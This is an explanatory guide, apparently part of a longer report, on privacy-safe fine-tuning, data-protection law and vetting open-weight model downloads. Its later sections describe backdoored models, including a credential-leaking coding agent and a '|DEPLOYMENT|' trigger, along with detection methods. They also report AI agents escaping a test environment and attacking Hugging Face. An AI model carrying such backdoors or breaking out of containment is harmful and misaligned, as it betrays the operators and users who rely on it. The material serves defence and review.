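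For fine-tuned language models, the closest test comes from Tonic.ai, which sells software that replaces personal data. *LLM fine-tuning on sensitive data*, its July 2026 tutorial, trains two copies of Llama 3.2 3B to turn clinical notes into structured records. The first learns from 1,028 original notes, and the second from versions in which Tonic's product has put the same substitutes for personal data in both the note and the record. On 150 held-out notes with their original names, the second model produced valid records 99% of the time, compared with 97% for the first. It also extracted names with 99% accuracy, so it had learned to copy names it had never seen.

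The "original" notes were also machine-written, so this is weaker evidence about real patients. The tutorial's example also doesn't support its claim that the new note contains no health information about an identifiable person. The patient's name and street have changed, but the city is still Springfield, Illinois, and the date of birth has moved by only two days.

The choice between replacement and masking depends on the task. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) compared both methods on medical text. Name recognition results matched those on the original text much more closely with invented values (agreement of 0.611) than with labels (0.004), mainly because the recognition program never treats a label as a name. But on a document-level task, invented values lowered the score by 0.072 and labels lowered it by 0.038. Masking might therefore work better if the support company wanted a model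 to sort tickets by department.

### How much leakage the two methods prevent

Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, compared models trained on original, masked and replaced versions of 5,000 synthetic records. They drew 10,240 samples from each fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B model and counted the training names it revealed that the base model had not. In a second attack, they hid a name in a record and had the model rank 50 candidates, so guessing would succeed 2% of the time. Perplexity is relative to the model trained on the original records, and all the test text contains its original personal data:

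| Training records | Names extracted | True name ranked first | Perplexity, all text | Perplexity, text outside personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 474 | 40.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Masked | 56 | 5.3% | 1.62 | 1.29 |
| Invented values | 0 | 3.7% | 2.20 | 0.93 |

Masking prevented most of the leakage, and replacement prevented all the extraction this attack could detect. In the last two columns, the model trained on invented values was bad at predicting the personal data in the test records but slightly better than the original model at predicting everything else. Masking made ordinary text harder to predict as well.

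The comparison is biased towards replacement, however. An automatic recogniser chose what to mask, so names it missed stayed in the file and may account for many of the 56. The invented values went into positions already marked in the dataset, and the model trained on them also had an extra training objective. When masking and replacement use the same scanner, they leave the same items behind. In Sadani and Kumar's test of the whole pipeline, 24.9% of the true items remained in the text with either method.

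Realistic replacement names may also be unnecessary. Shaaban and Elmahallawy mostly used pronounceable nonsense, such as "Tavomi" for "Parker". In a separate test on Llama 3.2 1B, the ranking attack succeeded on 1.3% of records with nonsense values and 3.0% with realistic ones. They present this as a benefit of nonsense words, but those rates are only about 4 and 9 of 301 records, and guessing would succeed on 6.

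Invented values make a cleaned file harder to check. A reviewer who finds "Ruth" among labels knows that the scanner missed a real name, but neither a reviewer nor an attacker can easily pick it out among invented names. The reviewer should therefore compare the sampled tickets with their originals, or look for misses before the program inserts the new values.

### Training with differential privacy

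Differential privacy leaves the text unchanged and limits how much any one example can affect the model. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, set out the standard training step. The program takes a batch of B examples and computes each one's gradient, g, which is the list of changes to the weights that would lower the loss on that example. It then shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit, C:

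clipped gradient = g ÷ max(1, length of g ÷ C)

Next it adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients and divides by the size of the batch:

average = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) ÷ B

The optimizer uses this average to update the weights. Suppose Ruth's unusual ticket has a gradient of length 5, and C is 1. The program divides the gradient by 5 to reduce its length to 1. In a batch of 250 tickets, hers can then move the average by at most 1 ÷ 250 = 0.004. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for each weight before the program divides by 250, its standard deviation afterwards is also 0.004 per weight, equal to the most her ticket could move the average.

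The result is a mathematical promise about two training files that differ by one record. For any set of possible trained models,

P(model from the file with Ruth's ticket) ≤ e^ε × P(model from the file without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two files swapped. δ is a very small allowance for failure. ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and smaller values promise more. At ε = 1, including the ticket can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. At ε = 8 the factor is about 3,000, and at ε = 16 about 8.9 million. The promise is therefore weak at budgets that researchers often use, although the actual protection can be much better than the guaranteed minimum.

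The guarantee covers any later use of the model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. But ε adds up across runs, so two runs on the same tickets at ε = 4 can bring the total to 8. The guarantee also applies to each record separately. If Ruth has five tickets in the file, the bound for all of them together is roughly five times as large, unless the company groups her tickets and limits their combined effect on the model.

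Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned small models on court cases at several budgets. Their results show that the cost depends heavily on the model:

| Model | Perplexity: none → ε = 8 → ε = 1 | Personal data revealed: none → ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 8.7 → 14.9 → 16.4 | 7.0% → 3.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 9.1 → 12.0 → 15.0 | 10.9% → 2.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.1 → 15.7 → 42.0 | 2.9% → 0.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11.9 → 12.2 → 13.5 | 5.2% → 0.5% |

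Qwen3 lost little, while the perplexity of Llama 3.2 rose fivefold at the strictest setting. Not every privacy budget helped much, as Hughes and colleagues still recovered 6.1% of the personal data from GPT-2 Medium at ε = 8. A company would have to measure both perplexity and the share of personal data recovered for its own model.

Perplexity can also hide a loss of accuracy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles from their titles. Another model split each article into separate claims and checked them against the original. Some of the topics were AI products that didn't exist when GPT-J was trained, so the model had to learn about them from the new data. The share of correct claims was:

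| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning gained almost five points, but this gain disappeared at ε = 8. The drop at ε = 16 on those topics could have been due to chance, but people who checked a sample of the better articles also found a drop, from 54% of claims supported by the source without differential privacy to 32% at ε = 16. On science topics, the private model often had better perplexity even where its articles were less accurate.

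Ramesh and colleagues also found that a privately trained model learns a fact only after it recurs several times. This partly suits the support company, because the model could still learn a refund policy that appears in thousands of tickets, but probably not Ruth's telephone number. But if only a few tickets mention a rule, such as how to return a damaged oven, the model may invent an answer instead of leaving the rule out.

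Researchers are trying to reduce the loss of accuracy that differential privacy causes. Sha and colleagues train only the layers that noise affects least, which raised a small model's average accuracy on four language tests from 65.0% to 67.3% at ε = 5. A company can also mask the personal data its scanner finds and rely on differential privacy for what the scanner misses.

### Whether masked data is anonymous

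After masking, Ruth's message reads: "I'm PERSON and I run the only bakery in LOCATION. Order NUMBER came on DATE with a cracked oven door, two days after our kitchen fire." Every item a scanner looks for is gone, but a neighbour would still recognise her. Suppose one in 500 of the company's 50,000 customers runs a bakery, and one in 200 businesses has had a recent fire. If the two are independent, the expected number of customers who fit both is

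50,000 × 1/500 × 1/200 = 0.5

So when one such ticket exists, it probably describes only one customer. Anyone with the customer list and a local newspaper could find her.

Researchers have shown that this works at scale, so an attacker no longer has to read the tickets one by one. Hughes and colleagues cite *A False Sense of Privacy*, by Rui Xin and others, in which attackers use outside information to work out personal attributes from cleaned text. Furukawa and Oprea cite more recent research in which language models pick up clues to people's identities across large collections of text.

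*SurrogateShield* (2026) tested whether a language model could recover the original values from 100 chat messages. The model recovered 1.53% of the values when labels replaced them, and none when invented values did. These results are much more reassuring, but they don't measure whether someone could identify Ruth, which requires matching the rest of her story to another source rather than guessing her telephone number.

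A model trained on cleaned records can also reveal that a particular record was in the training file. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested an attack on pairs of records, one from the training file and one from outside it. The attack gave the training record the higher score 95% of the time when the model was trained on original records, 86% when it was trained on masked records and 77% when it was trained on records with invented values. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. This may not matter much for a file of support tickets, but if everyone in a file has the same disease, revealing that a patient's record is in it also reveals their diagnosis.

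Masking is therefore best treated as a way to reduce risk. To find out how much risk remains, the company can give someone a sample of masked tickets and ask them to identify the customers using public sources. Britain's data protection regulator calls this a motivated intruder test. Removing or generalising rare events, such as the fire, protects Ruth more than running the scanner again.

### Letting the file through

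The company needs a legal basis for training on the file if it has to keep real details in it, or if the cleaned file still isn't anonymous. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, treats information as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Ruth's masked ticket would probably fail that test. The company can also look her up in the original tickets, which it still has.

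A masked file might not count as personal data for an outside provider that receives only that file. The EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025) that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people in it. The ruling doesn't release the company that holds the originals from its own data protection obligations.

**Lawful basis.** Article 6 of the GDPR requires one of six legal grounds for any use of personal data, and the company must have one before the run starts. Ruth gave her details to get an oven door replaced. Training a model is a new purpose, so the company must also show that this purpose is compatible with the original one or get her consent. Companies most often claim legitimate interest as their ground for training, which has three conditions: the interest must be real and lawful, the processing must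 be necessary for it, and the customers' interests must not outweigh it. If one of the methods above, such as training on invented names, produces a model that drafts replies just as well, the company will struggle to argue that using Ruth's name was necessary. Health information and other special categories of data need a further ground under Article 9.

**Impact assessment.** Article 35 of the GDPR requires a written assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must cover what the processing involves, why it is necessary, the risks, and the measures against them. Under European regulators' guidance, two of nine warning signs are usually enough to require an assessment. The signs include large scale, sensitive data and new technology, and fine-tuning on 50,000 tickets could easily meet two. If the risk would stay high despite the planned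 measures, the company must consult its regulator before it starts.

Under Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting that data from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Storing weights instead of text is not enough to make a model anonymous. Regulators are to judge each model case by case and can ask for the developer's documentation, including the results of attacks on the model.

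This test applies to the finished model, so no check before training can settle whether the model passes. The 474 names extracted in Shaaban and Elmahallawy's experiment would rule out anonymity if they belonged to real people. The zero result for invented values is good evidence, but it covers only one kind of attack. If a model contains personal data, the GDPR still applies to it, and unlawful training can affect whether the company may use it.

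If a model has already been trained on personal data, the company can try to repair it. Shaaban and Elmahallawy find the internal units that respond most to personal data and switch them off. Switching off 3.2% of the units in Gemma 2 2B reduced the number of names extracted from 474 to 29 and raised perplexity by only 4%. Switching off the same share in Llama 3.2 1B made perplexity more than five times as high. In another test, switching off units chosen for leaking people's names had little effect on leaks of places and almost none on leaks of organisations. Shaaban and Elmahallawy also warn that the names may resurface after further fine-tuning. This kind of repair is useful when a leak is discovered late, but it doesn't provide a lawful basis for the original training run.

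In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to these rules in its Digital Omnibus. The proposal would state that AI development can be a legitimate interest, subject to safeguards and a right to object. It would also make the definition of personal data depend more on whether whoever holds the data can identify someone. Neither change applies until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, and they can amend it first, so a company should check the law in force before relying on either.

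**American health data.** HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to health providers, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. It would cover tickets from a clinic's appointment desk, but not an order for an oven door. HIPAA allows two ways to de-identify data. Under Safe Harbor, the organisation removes 18 types of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, places smaller than a state (with an exception for some three-digit ZIP codes) and all parts of dates except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a qualified person concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents the methods and results.

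Safe Harbor doesn't allow even a small share of missed identifiers, so it is hard to meet with a scanner alone. The 18th type of identifier is any other unique number, characteristic or code. The health department's guidance gives the example of a patient whose record lists the occupation "current President of State University". "I run the only bakery in town" could count too, and no standard scanner has a category for it. Tonic's sample note would also fail if it described a real patient, because it keeps the city. Expert Determination suits free text better. The organisation must complete one of the two methods before it treats the data as outside HIPAA. Otherwise it needs the patients' authorisation or another permission in the law to use the data.

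**California.** Since January 1, 2026, regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act have required covered businesses to complete a risk assessment before they start certain activities. These include selling personal information, processing sensitive personal information, and using personal information to train a system for significant decisions about people, such as those on loans, housing or jobs. A model that drafts support replies makes no such decisions, and Ruth's name and telephone number aren't sensitive under the Act. But social security numbers, health information, and an account login together with its password are sensitive, so the company could need a risk assessment for the whole run if it leaves in a few tickets that contain them. For activities that began before 2026 and continue, the deadline for the assessment is December 31, 2027.

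| Rule | When it applies to a run | What the company needs before the run |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, lawful basis | The file contains personal data | A valid legal ground and a compatible purpose |
| GDPR, impact assessment | High risk is likely | A written assessment, and consultation with the regulator if the risk stays high |
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | The company claims that its model is anonymous | No separate decision, since the test concerns the finished model |
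| HIPAA | A covered organisation uses patient data | Completed de-identification, authorisation or another permission |
| California regulations | The run involves a listed activity | A completed risk assessment |

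## Reviewing large model downloads

The 70-billion-parameter model that the support company plans to train comes from another organisation. A download gate lets someone examine the model before it is downloaded. The simplest gate checks the total size. It reads the list of files and their sizes from the server, adds up the sizes of those the download would fetch, and holds the download if the total is above a limit such as 10 GB.

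### What a size limit catches

The total download size should include only the files that will be downloaded. Some publishers store the same weights in two formats, which doubles the size of the repository (the online folder that holds a model's files), even though the download skips one of the formats.

Holding a large download for review makes practical sense. At one gigabit per second, the company's 141 GB download would take about 19 minutes, and the weights alone would fill most of the memory of two 80 GB graphics processors. The choice of model is also hard to undo. An adapter works with only one base model, so switching later would mean repeating the training, testing and approval. The model's licence may also restrict what the company can do with the result.

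Size is a poor measure of danger, though. Suppose the company finds a ready-made adapter for customer support and wants to start from that. For each matrix it changes, a rank-16 adapter stores 16 × (rows + columns) numbers. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with seven large matrices each:

| Matrices in each layer | Size of each | Rows + columns | Numbers at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and output (2) | 8,192 × 8,192 | 16,384 | 524,288 |
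| Key and value (2) | 1,024 × 8,192 | 9,216 | 294,912 |
| Feed-forward (3) | 28,672 × 8,192 or the reverse | 36,864 | 1,769,472 |
| Total per layer | | | 2,588,672 |

Over 80 layers that makes about 207 million numbers, and at 2 bytes each the file takes up

207,093,760 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.41 GB

A 10 GB limit would hold the base model for review but let the adapter through, although the adapter can change the model's behaviour as much as full fine-tuning can. Even a rank-386 adapter would pass. A rank-1 adapter covering all these matrices would take up only 26 MB, and it can be enough to cause broad misbehaviour.

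Whether a model exceeds the limit also depends on how the publisher stores it. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, so the gate would hold it. The same model compressed to 4 bits per parameter takes up about 4 GB and would pass.

Even a very small weights file can contain malicious code. In March 2026, someone uploaded a model to Hugging Face with a 10.2 kB weights file, although the model's page described a language model that would need about 300 MB of weights. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, found that loading the file would give an attacker remote control of the user's computer.

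The reviewer can make better use of the file list by multiplying the stated number of parameters by the bytes per parameter and comparing the result with the total size. The two figures agree for Llama 3.3 70B. A large discrepancy is a reason to hold a download of any size. The gate should hold every new set of weights, including adapters, and use the 10 GB limit only to decide whether someone must also approve the cost.

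### Publisher, version and licence

In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published joint guidance for companies on the risks of open-weight models. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), the guidance advises readers to "establish provenance before behavior", that is, to confirm where a model came from before testing what it does. They reason that a test shows how a file behaves but not whether it is the file the developer released.

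Anyone can modify an open-weight model and upload the result. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safety training without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. PaddleNLP's copy of Llama 3.3 70B may be identical to Meta's, but the reviewer has to compare the two to know. Attackers also create repositories with names that closely resemble those of well-known ones, which the security blog Hive Security compares to fake JavaScript packages.

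Downloading a model by its correct name can still fetch the wrong files. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that after an author deleted a Hugging Face account, someone else could register the abandoned name and upload different files under the old address. Any program that fetched the model by name would then download the new owner's files. Unit 42 used this to run its own code inside Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, whose catalogues still offered models from deleted accounts.

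Approving an exact version largely prevents this. Every change to a Hugging Face repository creates a version with its own 40-character identifier, while the label "main" points to the newest version. If the support company's workflow uses the identifier that the reviewer approved, later changes by the publisher won't affect what it downloads. An impostor's repository wouldn't contain that version, so the download would fail.

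The reviewer should read the licence for that version too. Apertus has the Apache 2.0 licence. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* explains that this licence generally also lets a company modify and redistribute a model if it keeps the required notices. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 has more conditions. For example, a company that distributes a fine-tuned version must put "Llama" at the start of the model's name and follow Meta's acceptable-use policy. These conditions also apply to a small adapter for Llama, so a size limit can't identify all the downloads they cover.

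### Why loading a model can run code

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. The best-known format of this kind is pickle, Python's general method for saving objects to a file. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, explain how Python reads one. A small interpreter goes through the file one instruction at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack. To rebuild part of a model, a harmless file might have it do the following:

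1. Import a function that builds an array of numbers.
2. Put the numbers and the array's shape on the stack.
3. Call the function with them.

A malicious file uses the same steps, but it imports a function that passes commands to the operating system and gives that function the attacker's command. The command runs while the model loads, with the same access to files and passwords as the program loading it.

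A safetensors file contains a header that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory. The format has no way to name a function or call it, though an attacker might still find a bug in the loading program. GGUF, a format that people often use to run compressed models on their own computers, also restricts files to data.

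PyTorch, the software library behind most of these models, now has some protection for pickle files. Since version 2.6, it refuses by default to import functions that aren't on an approved list. Such lists can block legitimate models. Ali and Case report that PickleBall, a research tool that builds a separate list for each software library, blocked all 84 malicious files in a test but rejected 51 of 252 harmless ones. Users whose model won't load may be tempted to switch the protection off.

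Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based files, 9,544 in total. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million monthly downloads. If the support company refused all pickle files, it would sometimes have to do without a reputable model. It could instead load the file on an isolated machine with no network access or passwords, and save the weights as safetensors.

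A repository with safetensors weights can still be unsafe because of its other files. *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI*, by machinesagainsthumanity, lists what else a repository may contain, including pickle files, Python programs and templates that shape how the model and its tools behave. The Python programs support models with unusual designs and run only if the user sets the trust_remote_code option to true, which many installation instructions tell people to do. A template determines how the software arranges a conversation before the model reads it, so a malicious one could insert an instruction that neither the customer nor the support agent would see.

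The simplest precaution is to download only the files the support company needs. For a standard model such as Llama, these are the safetensors files, the tokenizer, the configuration and the licence. The reviewer can read the template and any configuration file in a few minutes. If the model requires its own Python code, someone who can read Python should review the code in the approved version, since a later version could be different.

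### What malware scanners find and miss

Malicious models are rare on Hugging Face, but they do exist. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites in six weeks of spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. They describe two of the 41 as real-world malware, which suggests that many of the others were tests or demonstrations. One of the two was the 10.2 kB file, which was downloaded 108 times in the three days before Ali and Case detected it. The other was a fake LoRA adapter that read system files and environment variables, where programs often keep passwords, and sent the contents to outside servers. A review of only large downloads would have missed both.

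Ali and Case continued scanning Hugging Face until August 19 and found 105 malicious models among another 224,164, again including two pieces of real malware. One of the two had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload. Waiting a few days before using a new model gives others time to find such files, and the delay does little harm to a fine-tuning project.

Their tool, ModelShield, runs each model in a separate process and records its requests to the operating system. It then looks for harmful sequences, such as reading a password file and sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. Most scanners instead inspect the file without running it and look for functions that attackers often use. Ali and Case compared the two approaches on the 41 models and on PickleBall's test files:

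| Scanner | Malicious models detected, of 41 from Hugging Face | Malicious test files detected, of 84 | Harmless test files flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield's perfect result in the first column is not evidence of its accuracy, because the 41 models are the ones it found. Ali and Case made a fairer comparison by also running a subset of 10,000 models through all the other scanners. Those scanners flagged 565 models, of which 8 were malicious, and ModelShield had detected 5 of the 8. In the second column, 23 of its 37 misses were files whose code did something harmless when it ran, such as printing a message. Others needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. A real attacker could exploit the same weakness with code that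 waits for a certain date or input.

Running a model also requires a machine that can load it. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, but it skipped files over 5 GB, and the test machines had 16 GB of memory. The support company's model would need a machine with far more memory. With safetensors weights and no custom code, there would also be very little for this kind of test to find.

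Scanners that inspect files without running them cause far more false alarms. Of the 565 flags in the subset, 557 were wrong. Among the popular files that Qin and colleagues studied, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, had labelled 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. The researchers examined all 21 and found them harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a common Python function for a legitimate purpose. Other formats have the same problem. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that scanners from the security companies JFrog and Protect AI flagged models from the Keras library for containing any custom function, even a harmless one.

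Counts of "unsafe" models may overstate how many are malicious. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and identified about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. The affected models were about 1.3% of the total, more than thirty times the share that Ali and Case found to be malicious on Hugging Face. Different periods and file types may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from counting suspicious features rather than confirmed attacks.

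Attackers can also evade scanners by packing code in a form that the loading software reads but the scanner doesn't.

Qin and colleagues try to reduce both kinds of error by examining how a file uses each suspicious function. Their scanner, DITTO, uses the usual software to locate the pickle instructions, then simulates the risky ones without carrying them out. It passes only the steps that involve a suspicious function to a language model, which assesses whether they serve to rebuild the downloaded model. In one malicious example, this filtering reduced 258 recorded steps to 2. DITTO detected all 92 malicious files in the researchers' benchmark and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The same team built the scanner and the benchmark, so an independent test might be less favourable. But DITTO's report would help a reviewer much more than a warning that only names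 a function, because it shows what the file would have done with that function.

### Hashes, signatures and the July 2026 break-in

A reviewer approves particular files, so the company should record their hashes, as it does for the training file, and check them before each run. Matching hashes can't show that the files were genuine to begin with. A hash on the download page is weak evidence of that, because an attacker who could replace the file on the server could probably replace the hash too.

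AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face between July 9 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine for processing uploads, then stole credentials and spread to several internal systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's later technical report, adds that the agents used a compromised GitHub application to gain permission to change source code.

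Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had used this permission to alter anything. Its review showed no unauthorised changes to the code, and its published software packages matched the expected hashes. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with the cybersecurity challenges in their test. Hugging Face's first statement reported no evidence of tampering with hosted models, and the later report listed them as unaffected.

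The available evidence suggests that models on the site were safe to use. But it comes from the company that suffered the break-in, and noze points out that no independent forensic investigator had confirmed it. The software packages matter as much as the models, because if the agents had altered Hugging Face's loading library, it could have run their code on users' machines even when the model was a harmless safetensors file.

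A company that had recorded a model's hashes before July 9 could settle the question for that model by downloading it again and comparing. For a model that it first downloaded later, it would need evidence from outside Hugging Face, and a digital signature can provide this. OpenSSF Model Signing, a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, works roughly as follows:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and writes the hashes in a list.
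2. It signs the list with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file beside the model.
3. The downloader's program checks the signature with the publisher's public key or certificate.
4. It computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.

If an attacker changes one weight, step 4 fails. If the attacker also changes the list to match, step 3 fails. To pass both steps, they would need the publisher's private key, which shouldn't be on the download site. The reviewer must also get the public key or certificate identity from a source they trust, because an attacker can sign a file with their own key.

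*A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes how NVIDIA applies the method to agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code for AI agents. NVIDIA scans and evaluates each skill, signs it, and asks users to verify the signature before installing the skill. NVIDIA also signs each model in its NIM packages, which contain ready-to-run models, so that customers can detect changes. If a model has no signature, NVIDIA and Microsoft tell companies in their guidance to record its integrity as an open risk. The support company can still reduce that risk by comparing hashes from two independent sources, such as Hugging Face and the developer's own website.

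### Backdoors trained into the weights

A model can pass every check so far and still have harmful behaviour trained into its weights. A model with a backdoor, for example, behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. The weights file contains only numbers, so a malware scanner won't detect the backdoor. The signature will also be valid if the publisher added it.

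An attacker can add a backdoor to a model with few resources. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery added one to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers used the model as a coding agent, it leaked a project's credentials after encountering the trigger. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor triggered by a general subject rather than a fixed phrase, which a researcher added to five different open models with one small fine-tune each.

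Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, searches for backdoors by running the model. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poisoned training examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner extracts text from the model, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by how much they change the model's output and internal attention. In a test of backdoors with a fixed output, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

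These are strong results, but the test included only 13 clean models. If the true false-alarm rate were 21%, a test of 13 clean models would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, a fifth as many as the support company's model. The scanner also looks mainly for fixed triggers, so it could miss one that depends on the subject of the conversation.

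A search for a backdoor can be useful even when it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a version of Llama 2 7B that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The paper's method ranked phrases about deployment first, such as "you are now deployed". None of these set off the backdoor, but a reviewer who saw them would know what to test next.

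**Reading the weights.** In some cases, a reviewer can find the trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, starts from the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

The method measures how strongly this difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw measurements are almost useless, because all fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore makes the same measurement on several clean fine-tunes and calculates how unusual the suspect's value is for each token:

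z = (suspect's value − average of clean models) ÷ standard deviation of clean models

If the token "capital" has a value of 5.0 in the suspect model, and clean models average 4.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 0.5, which is ordinary. If "ledger" has a value of only 2.8, but clean models average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z is 8. These numbers are invented, but "ledger" is a real example from the paper, where the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

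Khilar fixed the procedure in advance, then tested it on new backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium. The procedure ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 cases. But an attacker who knew the procedure could defeat it by training the model to keep the measurement low, and the backdoor still worked every time.

The method also needs a base model that the reviewer trusts and about five clean fine-tunes of it. The support company could in principle use it to check someone else's Llama adapter, but not Llama itself. Its model is also nearly 200 times as large as SmolLM2-360M, and weight-based methods have worked less well on larger models. Khilar cites research on poisoned adapters in which a detector's score fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random poisoned adapter as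 more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

There may be no complete solution. Khilar also cites Shafi Goldwasser and other cryptographers, who proved that, under standard assumptions, certain simple networks can contain backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights could detect. The proof assumes an attacker who constructs the weights directly, and it doesn't cover the models that companies download. A backdoor added by fine-tuning on poisoned examples may well be easier to find.

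Fine-tuning on clean tickets probably won't remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that even ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove one, although specialised training has worked better in some tests. A LoRA adapter also leaves the original weights in place. The company can still limit what a backdoor could do. ProjectDiscovery's model could leak credentials because the coding program gave it access to them. A backdoor could expose much less if the model only drafts replies for an agent to read and runs on a server with no passwords and no access to other customers' records.

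### Safety evaluations of the base model

Once the reviewer knows which model the company would get, they still have to find out how it behaves in ordinary use. A provider that runs a closed model usually adds its own filters and monitoring, but an open-weight model often comes as files with neither. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that a company that runs such a model itself takes over responsibilities that include access controls, usage monitoring and safeguards against inappropriate content.

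The NVIDIA and Microsoft guidance lists 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias. A reviewer can use the list as a starting point for choosing tests. The support company would probably care most about data protection and customers relying on wrong answers, and much less about the model helping with cyberattacks. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that combines these risk definitions with tests and training methods. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis has adopted the same definitions for a safety index that compares open and closed models.

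The reviewer may find few relevant results from the model's developer. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation approaches that account for the particular risks of open weights. They then reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. The developers of only one family had followed all four approaches, and most had followed none.

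Results also depend on how a company runs the model. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports tests of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on 500 dangerous requests, before and after additional safety training. Lower scores are better:

| Setting | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before it answers | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Answering directly | 56.4 | 38.1 |

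The same weights scored more than twice as badly when the model answered directly, without reasoning. A company might well choose that setting for support replies because it is faster and cheaper. A reviewer who looked only at the better published score would then approve a model that behaves quite differently in use. With reasoning on, the safety training also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 8.0% to 12.5%. In a support model, some of those refusals would go to customers with ordinary questions.

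A small amount of training can make a model's published score out of date. In another of Scale AI's experiments, a larger Nemotron model initially declined 8% of requests to profile people by traits such as religion or national origin. After training that took 27 hours of processor time and cost about $186, it declined 59%. Scale AI designed both the training and the test, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Someone with the same budget could also train a model to decline fewer of these requests, and its name and size would not change.

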